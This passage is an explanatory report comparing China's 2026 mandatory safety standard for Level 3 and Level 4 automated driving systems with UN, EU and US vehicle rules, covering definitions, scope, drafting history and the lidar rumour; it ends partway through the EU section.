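# China's 2026 safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving compared with UN, EU and US rules

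## What are Level 3 and Level 4, and which rules are being compared?

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory national standard for vehicles that drive themselves at Level 3 or Level 4, two steps on a six-step scale of driving automation. China issued it on 30 July 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced it on 4 August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for sustained periods.

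A United Nations forum adopted two sets of international rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The European Union has had a regulation for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The United States has no binding federal standard for how these systems drive, and relies on general vehicle-safety law and manufacturers' own declarations.

### One motorway trip at three levels

The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite by its number, J3016. SAE, an engineering society, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. J3016 sorts systems by what the person and the machine each have to do, from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, which has no limits on where or when it can drive. It is voluntary and contains no safety requirements.

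Suppose a woman drives to work along forty kilometres of motorway. Traffic is heavy, the weather is clear, and a crash has blocked two lanes halfway along the route.

In a Level 2 car, the system steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road the whole way. If there is a crash ahead, the driver has to notice it and brake or steer if the car does not, because the system is not required to warn them first. SAE International assigns these roles according to the system's design, so a driver who reads messages instead of watching the road is still the driver, and the car is still Level 2.

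In a Level 3 car, she drives up the slip road by hand and switches the system on once she is in the queue. The system then drives and monitors the road. She can look away from the road as far as local law allows, but she has to stay in the driver's seat, awake and able to drive. She is now the fallback user, the person who must be able to take over from a Level 3 system. When the system cannot find a way past the crash, it alerts her and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts down her phone and takes the wheel to steer around the wreck.

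At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat must do slightly more than answer alerts. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, they have to react even if the system sends no signal. SAE International calls this required state "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having watched the alarm.

In a Level 4 car on the same motorway she is a passenger, even though she sits behind the wheel. The system drives, watches the road and deals with its own failures. If one of its computers breaks down, it switches to a backup, moves out of the traffic lanes if it can, and stops. As her exit approaches, the system may offer her control, but if she has fallen asleep the car still has to reach a safe stop without her. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, sums up this level for the public as "system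 drives, you ride".

Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who has to act when the system cannot go on. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto an empty hard shoulder by themselves, but SAE International classes a car as Level 4 only if it can reach a safe stop in every situation within its limits that calls for one. A higher level can involve easier driving. One of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle confined to a military base in daylight at no more than 25 miles per hour, fits Level 4, though a Level 3 car in dense motorway traffic arguably has the more difficult job.

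One car can also offer several levels. Its level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on, so the commuter's car might run at Level 3 in the queue and at Level 2 on the open road beyond it. In practice, a rule for "Level 3 vehicles" is a rule for vehicles with a Level 3 feature, and it matters a good deal whether that feature is on.

China's national scale, GB/T 40429-2021, is broadly similar to SAE's. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN texts of June 2026 use a simpler division between "ADSF-1" features, which need a fallback user, and "ADSF-2" features, which do not. This split falls roughly where SAE separates Level 3 from Level 4.

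### The terms the rules share

The **dynamic driving task** is the real-time work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for hazards, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling to others. Choosing the destination, route and departure time is not part of it. The UN definition is close to SAE's. It covers the "real-time operational and tactical functions" of operating a vehicle, as quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

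A system that performs only part of this task, as at Level 2, is driver assistance. China draws the boundary in the same place as SAE. The voluntary standard that came before GB 44721-2026 reserves the name "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above, in Code of China's translation, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024).

The **operational design domain** is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a manufacturer designed the system. For the commuter's Level 3 car, it might be motorways without at-grade junctions, slow traffic, fair weather and visible lane markings. These limits are not always sharp. SAE International gives the example of a system that needs clear lane lines and reaches a stretch where they have faded. The system can bridge a short gap by following the car ahead or a digital map, but it has to hand over control if the lines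 stay hidden for longer. Chinese standards also use a wider term, "operational design conditions", which adds the state of the vehicle and of the people inside it.

A **takeover request** is the system's signal that the driver must resume driving. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene", Chinese standards use the term "intervention request", and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses "transition demand". The term applies to Level 3. A Level 4 car may show its passenger a very similar message, but safety does not depend on the passenger's response, so SAE International does not count the message as a request to intervene.

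A **minimal risk manoeuvre** is what the system does to bring the vehicle to a safe stop when neither it nor a person can continue the trip. Depending on the failure and the road, the vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive itself back to a depot. SAE International's J3016 defines the end state, a stable stop, as the "minimal risk condition". If the user of a Level 3 car never responds to a request to take over, the vehicle may brake to a stop along its path. J3016 treats this separately, as a "failure mitigation strategy", while the UN lane-keeping regulation counts it as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

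The terminology is still changing. A May 2026 drafting paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the new UN regulation. Readers who search the new UN texts for the older phrase may miss relevant passages.

Level 4 vehicles often carry nobody who could help, so their operators rely on people elsewhere. **Remote assistance** is advice or information that a person elsewhere sends to the vehicle without driving it. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops in front of an object that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The ADS does all the steering and braking. If the remote person steered or braked instead, that would be remote driving, which SAE International does not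 regard as automation.

### Type approval and self-certification

Under **type approval**, a public authority must approve a vehicle design, or type, before anyone may sell vehicles built to it. One approval covers every vehicle the manufacturer builds to that design. The manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles, the authority or a laboratory acting for it checks them against the regulations, and the authority issues a certificate. The authority later checks that vehicles leaving the factory still match the approved design. The EU and China both use type approval, as do the UN regulations, which rest on a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* that MIIT will enforce the new standard through product type approval.

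The US uses **self-certification**, which means the manufacturer tests its own vehicles and certifies that they meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding US performance standards for vehicles and equipment. No federal agency approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. Afterwards, NHTSA buys vehicles on the open market and tests them, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. No FMVSS currently contains a test of how well an ADS drives, so manufacturers have no federal standard against which to certify its driving.

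Approval by an authority and self-certification by the manufacturer differ in who checks the vehicles and whether the checks happen before or after the first sale. Neither method is inherently stricter, because an authority can approve vehicles against a lax rule, and a manufacturer that certifies its own cars can face heavy penalties under a demanding one.

### The instruments and where they stand

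The full title of China's standard, GB 44721-2026, is *Intelligent and connected vehicle – Safety requirements for automated driving system*. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the national standardisation administration approved it, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one, so the change from GB/T 44721-2024 to GB 44721-2026 made the standard mandatory. The final text is public, according to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, but it does not bind manufacturers until July 2027.

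**United Nations.** The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, is the UN body in which governments negotiate vehicle rules. Three of its texts matter for the comparison:

- *Regulation 157* covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its motorway lane while the driver stands by. WP.29 adopted it in June 2020 and it entered into force in January 2021, which makes it much the oldest rule in the group written specifically for Level 3.
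- *Regulation 185* deals with the approval of vehicles with regard to their ADS in general, including systems that need no fallback user. WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026.
- *Global Technical Regulation 26* (GTR 26) covers the same subject for countries in a separate agreement of 1998, the United States among them. WP.29 adopted it on the same day.

Regulation 185 was adopted in June 2026 but cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that one committee adopted the regulation at the June session and another established the GTR. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* then gave the time to entry into force as roughly one month, which was wrong for Regulation 185. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July opened a six-month period for objections,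 and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the member governments object.

GTR 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a January request for public comment, explains that each member country is expected to begin adopting some or all of a new GTR into its own rules, or to tell WP.29 why it cannot.

Work to revise both texts may start soon. In November 2026, China, the EU, the United States and four other governments asked WP.29 for authority to prepare amendments, with the first drafts due by January 2028. This comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler built it with language models and warns that it is not authoritative.

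**European Union.** Regulation 2018/858 is the framework law for approving all new vehicles. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), it also brings UN regulations into the EU system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation. Regulation 2019/2144, on general vehicle safety, replaced a 2009 regulation and has applied since July 2022. The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 under it in August 2022, setting procedures and technical specifications for the ADS of fully automated vehicles. All three are in force.

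**United States.** The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, or Vehicle Safety Act, gives the federal government the power to issue the FMVSS and order recalls. The standards cover the parts of the vehicle around the driving system, such as its brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviews 81 of them to determine how they apply to vehicles with an ADS and where an unconventional design might have trouble showing that it conforms. NHTSA leaves it to the states to regulate human drivers and vehicle operation.

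| Regime | Main instrument | Status in December 2026 | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | GB 44721-2026 | Issued; takes effect 1 July 2027 | MIIT |
| UN, lane keeping | Regulation 157 | In force since January 2021 | WP.29; national approval authorities |
| UN, ADS approval | Regulation 185 | Adopted by WP.29; objection period runs to end of January 2027 | WP.29; national approval authorities |
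| UN, global technical rules | GTR 26 | Established; needs national rules to take effect | WP.29; member governments |
| EU | Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144; Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | European Commission; national approval authorities |
| United States | Vehicle Safety Act and FMVSS | In force; no standard for how an ADS drives | NHTSA |

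## What is China's standard, and how did it become mandatory?

GB 44721-2026 grew out of a voluntary standard, GB/T 44721-2024. In September 2022 TC114, China's national committee for automotive standards, published a draft of "general technical requirements" for automated driving systems. It did so because the safety of automated vehicles was uneven and the industry had no common specification, according to SESEC (2022). The finished standard covered how a system performs the driving task, what it does when it cannot continue and how it interacts with the user, according to Code of China.

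Although it was only a recommended standard, local road tests of Level 3 cars and the first approvals of Level 3 models both used it as a technical reference, 葛 and 肖 (2026) report in *自动驾驶首部强标落地*, an article for the business outlet Yicai.

### From two permits to a binding text

Those approvals followed a pilot programme. In November 2023 MIIT and the ministries for public security, housing and transport invited applications for Level 3 and Level 4 models ready for mass production. Approved models could then run on public roads within a limited area. *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, sets out the conditions. The carmaker had to apply jointly with the organisation that would use the vehicles, and a safety officer had to sit in the driver's seat. The user organisation also had to monitor the vehicles in real time and meet requirements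 on accident liability, so a private buyer could hardly have qualified.

Two Level 3 models obtained conditional permits in 2025. 葛 and 肖 identify them as the Changan SL03, which may use its Level 3 function on specified roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox Alpha S, which may do so on specified roads in Beijing.

MIIT had TC114 start work on a mandatory standard in the same year. It published a consultation draft on 12 February 2026 and took comments until 13 April (SESEC, 2026). Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) highlights the draft's requirement that, if the driver ignores a takeover request, a Level 3 car must bring itself to a stop, if possible somewhere that does not block traffic.

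On 16 June MIIT published the approval draft, the near-final version sent for official sign-off. The public had until 24 June to comment, about a week, compared with two months for the February draft. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) lists a proposed start date that matches the final standard's, with extra time for models that already hold approval.

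The standard was issued on 30 July and announced on 4 August, but the full text came out about a month later. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported its release on 1 September. Most of the detailed commentary predates the full text and describes one of the two drafts, sometimes without this being clear.

### Why China made it mandatory

MIIT explains the standard as a response to the industry's growth. Its statement of 4 August, which 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reproduces in full, says that fast-moving technology, progress in road trials and the two permits of 2025 placed higher demands on standards. SESEC's summary of the February draft instead cites "public safety concerns" about self-driving cars. Neither the statement nor the summary names a crash.

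*China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, noted that Beijing had warned carmakers of tighter enforcement after a fatal 2025 crash involving a Xiaomi car. The crash is a poor explanation for this standard because the car was in assisted driving mode, which a standard for Level 3 and Level 4 would not have covered.

China has dealt with driver assistance separately. The government issued guidelines in February 2025, a month before the Xiaomi crash. The Star's *China drafts rules for driver assistance systems to boost safety* (2025) reported that in April, after the crash, the government told carmakers to be clearer about what their systems could do. A mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, followed. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver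 assistance systems* (2026), six months before the standard for Level 3 and Level 4.

Ian (2026) writes in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* that high-profile robotaxi incidents in China and abroad were part of the reason for the new standard, but does not say which ones. The public record may also be incomplete. In an April 2026 commentary, *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, the US law firm Sidley mentions allegations that Chinese authorities censored reports of deadly crashes involving autonomous vehicles.

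Sidley also reports that China's rules for automated vehicles were fragmented and often came from individual cities, some of which, including Beijing, had become more restrictive. A binding national standard could help with this problem.

Parts of the industry wanted the standard too. Ji Xuehong, who heads a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told 葛 and 肖 that leading carmakers already had the technology for Level 3 and urgently needed rules. Ji said a standard would give carmakers and traffic authorities a clear basis for putting the cars on the road. Companies that expect to meet the standard also have a commercial interest in it, because smaller rivals may struggle to do so. A vice-president of Momenta, a supplier of driving software that took part in discussions of the text, told the same reporters that the standard would strengthen the competitive position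 of leading suppliers with full testing capabilities.

On this evidence, the move from a few supervised cars towards ordinary sales is a better explanation than any single crash for why China made the standard mandatory. Accidents made tighter rules easier to justify, but the sources do not link that decision to a specific Level 3 or Level 4 accident.

### How the document is organised

The new standard turns the old one into law and expands it. The first revision listed in LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) is the addition of the word "safety" to the title. The 2024 text was mainly about what the system should do. According to 葛 and 肖, the main additions are inspections of the manufacturer's safety processes and safety case, provisions on implementation, and extra technical requirements for each of the two levels.

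MIIT's statement divides the requirements into four groups:

- **The manufacturer.** It must manage safety from design through production to the period after sale, and run its own simulations, track tests and road tests during development.
- **The driving.** The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. The standard also sets out how the system must behave in different scenarios, and when and how it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.
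- **The user.** Switching the system on and off must be safe, and its signals must be clear. A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. The manufacturer has to explain the system's level, its limits and the user's role.
- **The checks.** Inspectors examine the manufacturer's processes and its safety case, and an outside laboratory runs tests to confirm the results.

Sidley describes three important annexes to the February draft, in addition to its general requirements. One applied to Level 3 systems on motorways and urban expressways (fast through-roads in Chinese cities) and covered staying in lane, detecting other traffic, and handing control back to the driver. Another applied to Level 4 systems. It covered path planning, the driving task and detection, and limited what a remote assistant may do for the vehicle.

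The longest annex was about the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer has to describe what the system does and how it is built, identify the hazards, and show how it has reduced each risk or why it accepts what remains. The argument has three layers: claims, reasoning and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car can stop for a broken-down lorry in its lane. It would then have to explain why the sensors and brakes are good enough to do so, and support this with test results. Ian contrasts this with the industry's habit of citing test mileage or the number of cities where a system works.

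葛 and 肖 report that this annex was 17 pages long in the consultation draft. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026), an English report by the same two journalists a day later, gives the same length for the issued standard. Sidley counted 62 pages in the whole February draft, so the safety case took up roughly a quarter of it.

Three other mandatory standards deal with matters that GB 44721-2026 does not fully address. GB 44497-2024 covers driving data recorders, GB 44495-2024 covers cybersecurity, and GB 44496-2024 covers software updates, including over-the-air updates. All three date from August 2024 and formally took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, an amendment later that month limited the cybersecurity and software standards to passenger and goods vehicles and applied them from 1 July 2026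 to new vehicle types seeking approval. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that the February draft of GB 44721 required a recorder that meets GB 44497-2024.

### More numbers for Level 3 than for Level 4

Sidley's lawyers found that the February draft was much more detailed about Level 3, where a person is on hand to take over, than about Level 4, where there may be nobody in the driver's seat. The Level 4 part was shorter, and most of the few numerical limits applied to Level 3. They included speed limits tied to how far the car's sensors can detect and how hard it can brake, and lane-keeping requirements taken from UN Regulation 157.

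Accounts of the June approval draft fit this pattern. 杭州网's *假消息！小鹏高管回应L4级强制加激光雷达* (2026), a Hangzhou news site report, gives time limits in seconds for how a Level 3 car must monitor its driver. For Level 4, it lists manoeuvres but gives no figure for how well the vehicle must perform them. A vehicle that works only on motorways and urban expressways must be able to follow its lane, change lanes and move into the next lane to get round an obstacle. If it also works on other roads, it must be able to cross junctions other than roundabouts, reverse and make U-turns.

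One likely reason is that the drafters had an existing regulation to work from for Level 3 but not for Level 4. Regulation 157 had been in force for five years and already set limits for a car in a motorway lane. Level 4 covers robotaxis, lorries and shuttles on very different roads, and one set of numerical limits would be hard to write for all of them. This is an inference from the texts, since neither Sidley nor MIIT explains the difference.

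In practice, this gives the approving authority more to decide. Sidley criticizes the draft for relying on words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient" without defining them, which may leave officials a great deal of discretion. Level 4 vehicles face fewer fixed limits, so their approval depends more on the safety case and how inspectors judge it. Sidley compares the draft with the US federal standards, which by law must be objective but do not cover how an automated system drives. The firm worked from an AI-generated translation of the February text, so its general finding about the two levels is more reliable than its reading of particular words.

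### How MIIT relates the standard to the UN regulation

China helped to write the UN's global technical regulation, GTR 26, while drafting its own standard. MIIT says China led the work, and *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars* (Wu, 2026) gives the ministry's reasons. China was vice-chair of the UN working party on automated vehicles and co-chair of an informal group on what the systems must be able to do. It led the drafting of the sections on technical background, guiding principles and technical rationale, and submitted dozens of proposals on driving, user interaction and testing. It also supplied data from Chinese test tracks and roads.

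Saying that China "led" the work slightly overstates its role. Wu and SESEC both list the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan as partners, and SESEC says the six led it together. Judging by their titles, the sections of the regulation that Wu mentions also seem to be more explanation than requirements. The dozens of proposals are better evidence of China's influence on the requirements.

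According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, MIIT says that GB 44721-2026 covers all the core technical requirements of GTR 26. The ministry's August statement then names several additions:

- more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, with clearer safety boundaries between them
- fuller requirements for informing users and training them to operate the system
- a uniform set of standardised test scenarios, closer to Chinese traffic conditions.

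The annex on Level 3 motorway driving is the clearest example of the added detail. Its lane-keeping limits come from Regulation 157, an older and narrower UN text that China combined here with the general one. The test scenarios are a more distinctly Chinese addition, and foreign carmakers' existing test results may not match them.

SESEC, which advises European companies, takes a similar view of the overlap. It expects the shared requirements to simplify compliance for European firms, but warns that the local requirements and short timetable could raise their costs. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told Wu that China can keep stricter rules at home while staying compatible with global rules, which would help Chinese carmakers sell abroad.

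### Does the standard require lidar?

The standard does not require lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The claim that it does came from a video blogger's post on 19 June 2026, three days after the approval draft came out. The blogger said that Level 3 cars would need both cameras and millimetre-wave radar, that Level 4 cars would also need lidar, and that cars relying on cameras alone could not qualify. The post also gave the correct proposed start date, which made it more believable.

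Yu Tao, a vice-president of the carmaker XPeng, called the story false the same evening and pointed out that the draft did not contain the word "lidar". Yu compared the draft to China's battery-safety standard, which sets a level of safety and lets the manufacturer choose the battery chemistry. XPeng has a stake in the argument because its driving systems use cameras without lidar. But a news report, 九派财经's *L3必须双冗余、L4必须加激光雷达？* (2026), also found neither "lidar" nor "millimetre-wave" in the approval draft, and no such hardware rule in the drafters' explanatory note.

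盖世汽车's *L3强制加毫米波雷达，小鹏特斯拉纯视觉慌了？假的* (2026), from a Chinese car-industry news service, explains where the confusion probably arose. The approval draft requires redundancy in steering, braking, power supply and control systems, so that a single fault cannot prevent the car from reaching a safe state. The blogger seems to have read this as a requirement for two kinds of sensor. For sensing, the draft sets only performance requirements. The system must detect objects up to nine metres to either side of the vehicle and further ahead as speed rises, and compensate when conditions such as bad weather reduce what it can perceive.

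These accounts all concern the June draft. After the final standard was issued, Cui Dongshu told 葛 and 肖 that it does not require manufacturers to use any particular type of sensor.

The final standard names no sensor. In *China's Mandatory L3/L4 Standard for Autonomous Driving*, a market analysis for Counterpoint Research, Li (2026) argues that the standard still effectively favors a combination of sensor types over cameras alone, because it has strict requirements for fault tolerance and detection range.

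The point about detection range is plausible. Cameras detect less in darkness, glare and fog, while radar works in all three, so a car with both can more easily make up for lost vision. The fault-tolerance point is less clear, at least if the final text kept the June wording, because 盖世汽车 found that the explicit redundancy rules in that version covered steering, brakes and power, not sensors. Li's argument is also about what is easier to get approved, and a camera-only car could still pass if it met the same thresholds. The approval tests will have to show whether one can do so at motorway speed and in poor weather.

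## Which vehicles and uses does each set of rules cover?

GB 44721-2026 applies to passenger and goods vehicles with a Level 3 or Level 4 system, but not to automated parking. UN Regulation 157 covers only motorway-type roads, while the newer Regulation 185 also covers city streets. The EU limits most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 of each type a year. The US standards apply to every new vehicle, whatever its level of automation.

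Five examples make these boundaries easier to compare:

- a private saloon car with a Level 3 system for motorways
- a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals
- a heavy lorry that runs between two depots with nobody on board
- an automated parking function, which parks the car after its owner has got out at the entrance to a car park
- a knee-high delivery robot that carries groceries along the pavement at walking pace.

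### What the vehicle codes mean

The Chinese, UN and EU rules use the same letters to classify vehicles. M is for vehicles that carry people, N is for vehicles that carry goods, and L is for lighter vehicles such as motorcycles and quadricycles (small four-wheelers). The UN definitions are in the *Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles* from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts WP.29. GTR 26 uses numbers instead of letters because the 1998 agreement has its own classification.

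| Code | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| M1 | Cars, with up to eight seats besides the driver's |
| M2, M3 | Buses and coaches, up to 5 tonnes (M2) or heavier (M3) |
| N1 | Vans and light lorries up to 3.5 tonnes |
| N2, N3 | Lorries up to 12 tonnes (N2) or heavier (N3) |
| L6, L7 | Light quadricycles with a top speed of 45 km/h (L6) and heavier ones (L7) |
| Category 1 | Vehicles with four or more wheels, mainly for carrying people; roughly the same as M |
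| Category 2 | Vehicles with four or more wheels, mainly for carrying goods; roughly the same as N |

The saloon is an M1 vehicle and the lorry is N3. The robotaxi is also M1 because it carries only a few passengers, although the M1 definition is written for vehicles with a driver's seat.

UN experts have begun to use a new code, category X, when amending older regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R14* summarises one such amendment, which separates category X from automated vehicles that also have a manual driving mode. Category X therefore appears to mean vehicles that only the automated system can drive, like the robotaxi.

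The parking function is a feature of an ordinary car, so the vehicle code does not show whether a rule covers it. The delivery robot has no vehicle code.

### China: cars, buses and lorries, but not parking

China's new standard covers M and N vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's report on MIIT's announcement. USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026), a trade group notice, describes these vehicles as cars, buses and trucks from light to heavy. Level 2 systems have their own mandatory standard, and the new standard does not cover Level 5.

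MIIT's description of the scope mentions no particular type of road and no maximum speed, but each manufacturer still has to define the conditions in which its system works.

China's standard covers the saloon, the robotaxi and the lorry. Meeting it may not be enough for the robotaxi, which also has to meet GB 7258-2026, a general safety standard for motor vehicles that takes effect on the same day, 1 July 2027.

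Cities can restrict use further. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, registration rules that Shenzhen issued in February 2026 prohibit a vehicle from running a school-bus service or carrying hazardous materials while its automated system is driving, unless other laws allow it.

GB 44721-2026 excludes parking, which seems to be new. In Code of China's translation, the scope clause of the voluntary 2024 standard covers M and N vehicles and does not mention parking. MIIT published a draft of a separate mandatory standard for automated parking on 20 October 2026 and is taking comments until 19 December. The draft applies to the same vehicles and levels as GB 44721-2026. It includes technical requirements, data recording, safety documents, and physical and simulated tests.

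The proposed start date for the parking standard is 1 January 2028. Even if MIIT keeps to that date, automated driving in China will have a mandatory safety standard six months before automated parking does. A recommended standard for parking performance, GB/T 47031-2026, has been available since January 2026.

**Delivery robots.** Chinese authorities treat small delivery vehicles as "functional driverless vehicles", a group separate from ordinary motor vehicles. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, defines them as electric vehicles with no cab or driver's seat and a driving system at Level 4 or above. It generally lets them use any road except motorways, urban expressways and roads the government has closed to them.

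The local rules vary. Yantai, a coastal city in Shandong province, includes driverless street sweepers in its rules, but Longgang, another Shenzhen district, leaves them out. In October 2026 the city of Jining deleted an article that had allowed for trials of low-speed delivery and vending vehicles outside the normal number-plate system, but did not ban them.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would require central government departments to write national measures for these vehicles. Most existing rules cover vehicles on the road, so it is less certain how they apply to a robot that stays on the pavement.

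### UN Regulation 157: from 60 to 130 km/h

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) limits automated lane keeping to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. These are normally motorways, not city streets. The driver has to switch the system on and can override it at any time.

WP.29 widened the regulation in steps. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists the amendments by the date they entered into force:

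| In force from | Vehicles | Top speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Cars (M1) | 60 km/h | No |
| June 2022 | Cars, buses and goods vehicles (M and N) | 60 km/h | No |
| January 2023 | Cars, buses and goods vehicles (M and N) | 130 km/h | Yes |

The original version was for slow traffic, such as a motorway queue. Negotiators started with cars alone to finish on time, according to a later proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h* reports that WP.29 agreed in November 2021 to add lorries, buses and coaches.

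That amendment set a minimum braking performance of 5 metres per second squared for the heavier vehicles. At this rate, once the brakes take full effect, a vehicle needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h, so a system that drives at the higher speed has to recognise obstacles much further ahead.

A particular model may have a lower limit than the 130 km/h maximum. The manufacturer declares the highest speed its system can handle in ideal conditions. The system must keep to a lower speed when, for example, heavy rain shortens the range of its sensors.

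During a lane change, the system switches on the indicator and suspends lane keeping while the vehicle crosses the line. It then resumes lane keeping in the new lane and switches the indicator off. Manufacturers do not have to offer this function, but a vehicle that has it carries the letters "LC" on its approval mark.

In June 2025 WP.29 adopted tighter conditions for lane changes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). The system may make a routine lane change only on roads where it can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. Heavy buses and lorries may do so only if the lane they are entering has a speed limit for all types of vehicle. The amendment was probably written for stretches of German motorway without a speed limit, where a car can approach a lorry from behind at far more than 130 km/h.

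In *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a review for a US road-safety research centre, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) warn that higher speeds and lane changes may bring new safety problems. They found little evidence on how safe Level 3 cars are in real traffic. At the time, only Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had put Level 3 systems on the market.

Of the five examples, only the saloon qualifies under Regulation 157. The robotaxi and the lorry have no driver to take over, and the parking function works in places where people walk. The lorry could use a lane-keeping system on the motorway if it had a driver in the cab.

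### UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26: automated driving in general

Regulation 185 covers vehicle categories M1 to M3, N1 to N3, L6 and L7, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes uses ranging from motorways to complex city streets, so a Level 3 system no longer has to be a motorway lane-keeping system to be covered by a UN regulation.

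Quadricycles (categories L6 and L7) are included even though manufacturers have yet to develop automated ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the international motorcycle manufacturers' association told WP.29 in March 2026 that its members did not make such vehicles and that it saw no urgent need to amend the other rules for them.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the whole scope of GTR 26 is categories 1 and 2. The result for the saloon, the robotaxi and the lorry is the same as under Regulation 185.

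A robotaxi without a steering wheel needs more than approval of its driving system. Separate UN regulations cover its steering, brakes, seats and lights, and many were written for vehicles with a human driver. WP.29 therefore amended around ninety of these regulations in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving. For steering, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) describes a proposal to allow approval of automated vehicles that have no manual controls. Without such a change, a robotaxi might meet every requirement for automated driving but still not comply with the steering rules.

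The parking function probably falls within Regulation 185, because it performs the whole driving task and the published summaries of the regulation's scope list no exclusion for parking.

The delivery robot is too small for any of the listed categories. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups decided delivery robots and urban shuttles might need categories in future, depending on what governments and industry want. A delivery vehicle the size of a small car could already count as N1 or L7.

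### The EU: three uses and a limit of 1,500

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in categories M and N. It allows three uses:

- carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a city robotaxi does
- carrying them along a predefined route with a fixed start and end, known as "hub-to-hub"
- automated valet parking.

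The robotaxi fits the first use and the lorry fits the second. Either may also have a manual driving mode, in which case the EU calls it a "dual mode vehicle".

Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU for the first two uses. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) extended this quota to fully automated buses and heavier lorries from 6 December 2022. The EU's small-series quota for other buses and lorries of those sizes was zero. A limit of 1,500 is enough for a fleet in a few cities, but too low for a carmaker's normal sales of a model.

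The Commission had planned to adopt rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024. It has since done so only for parking, in two steps:

1. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, added technical requirements and tests for automated valet parking.
2. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published on 2 June, added valet parking to the list of systems that M and N vehicles in unlimited production may have.

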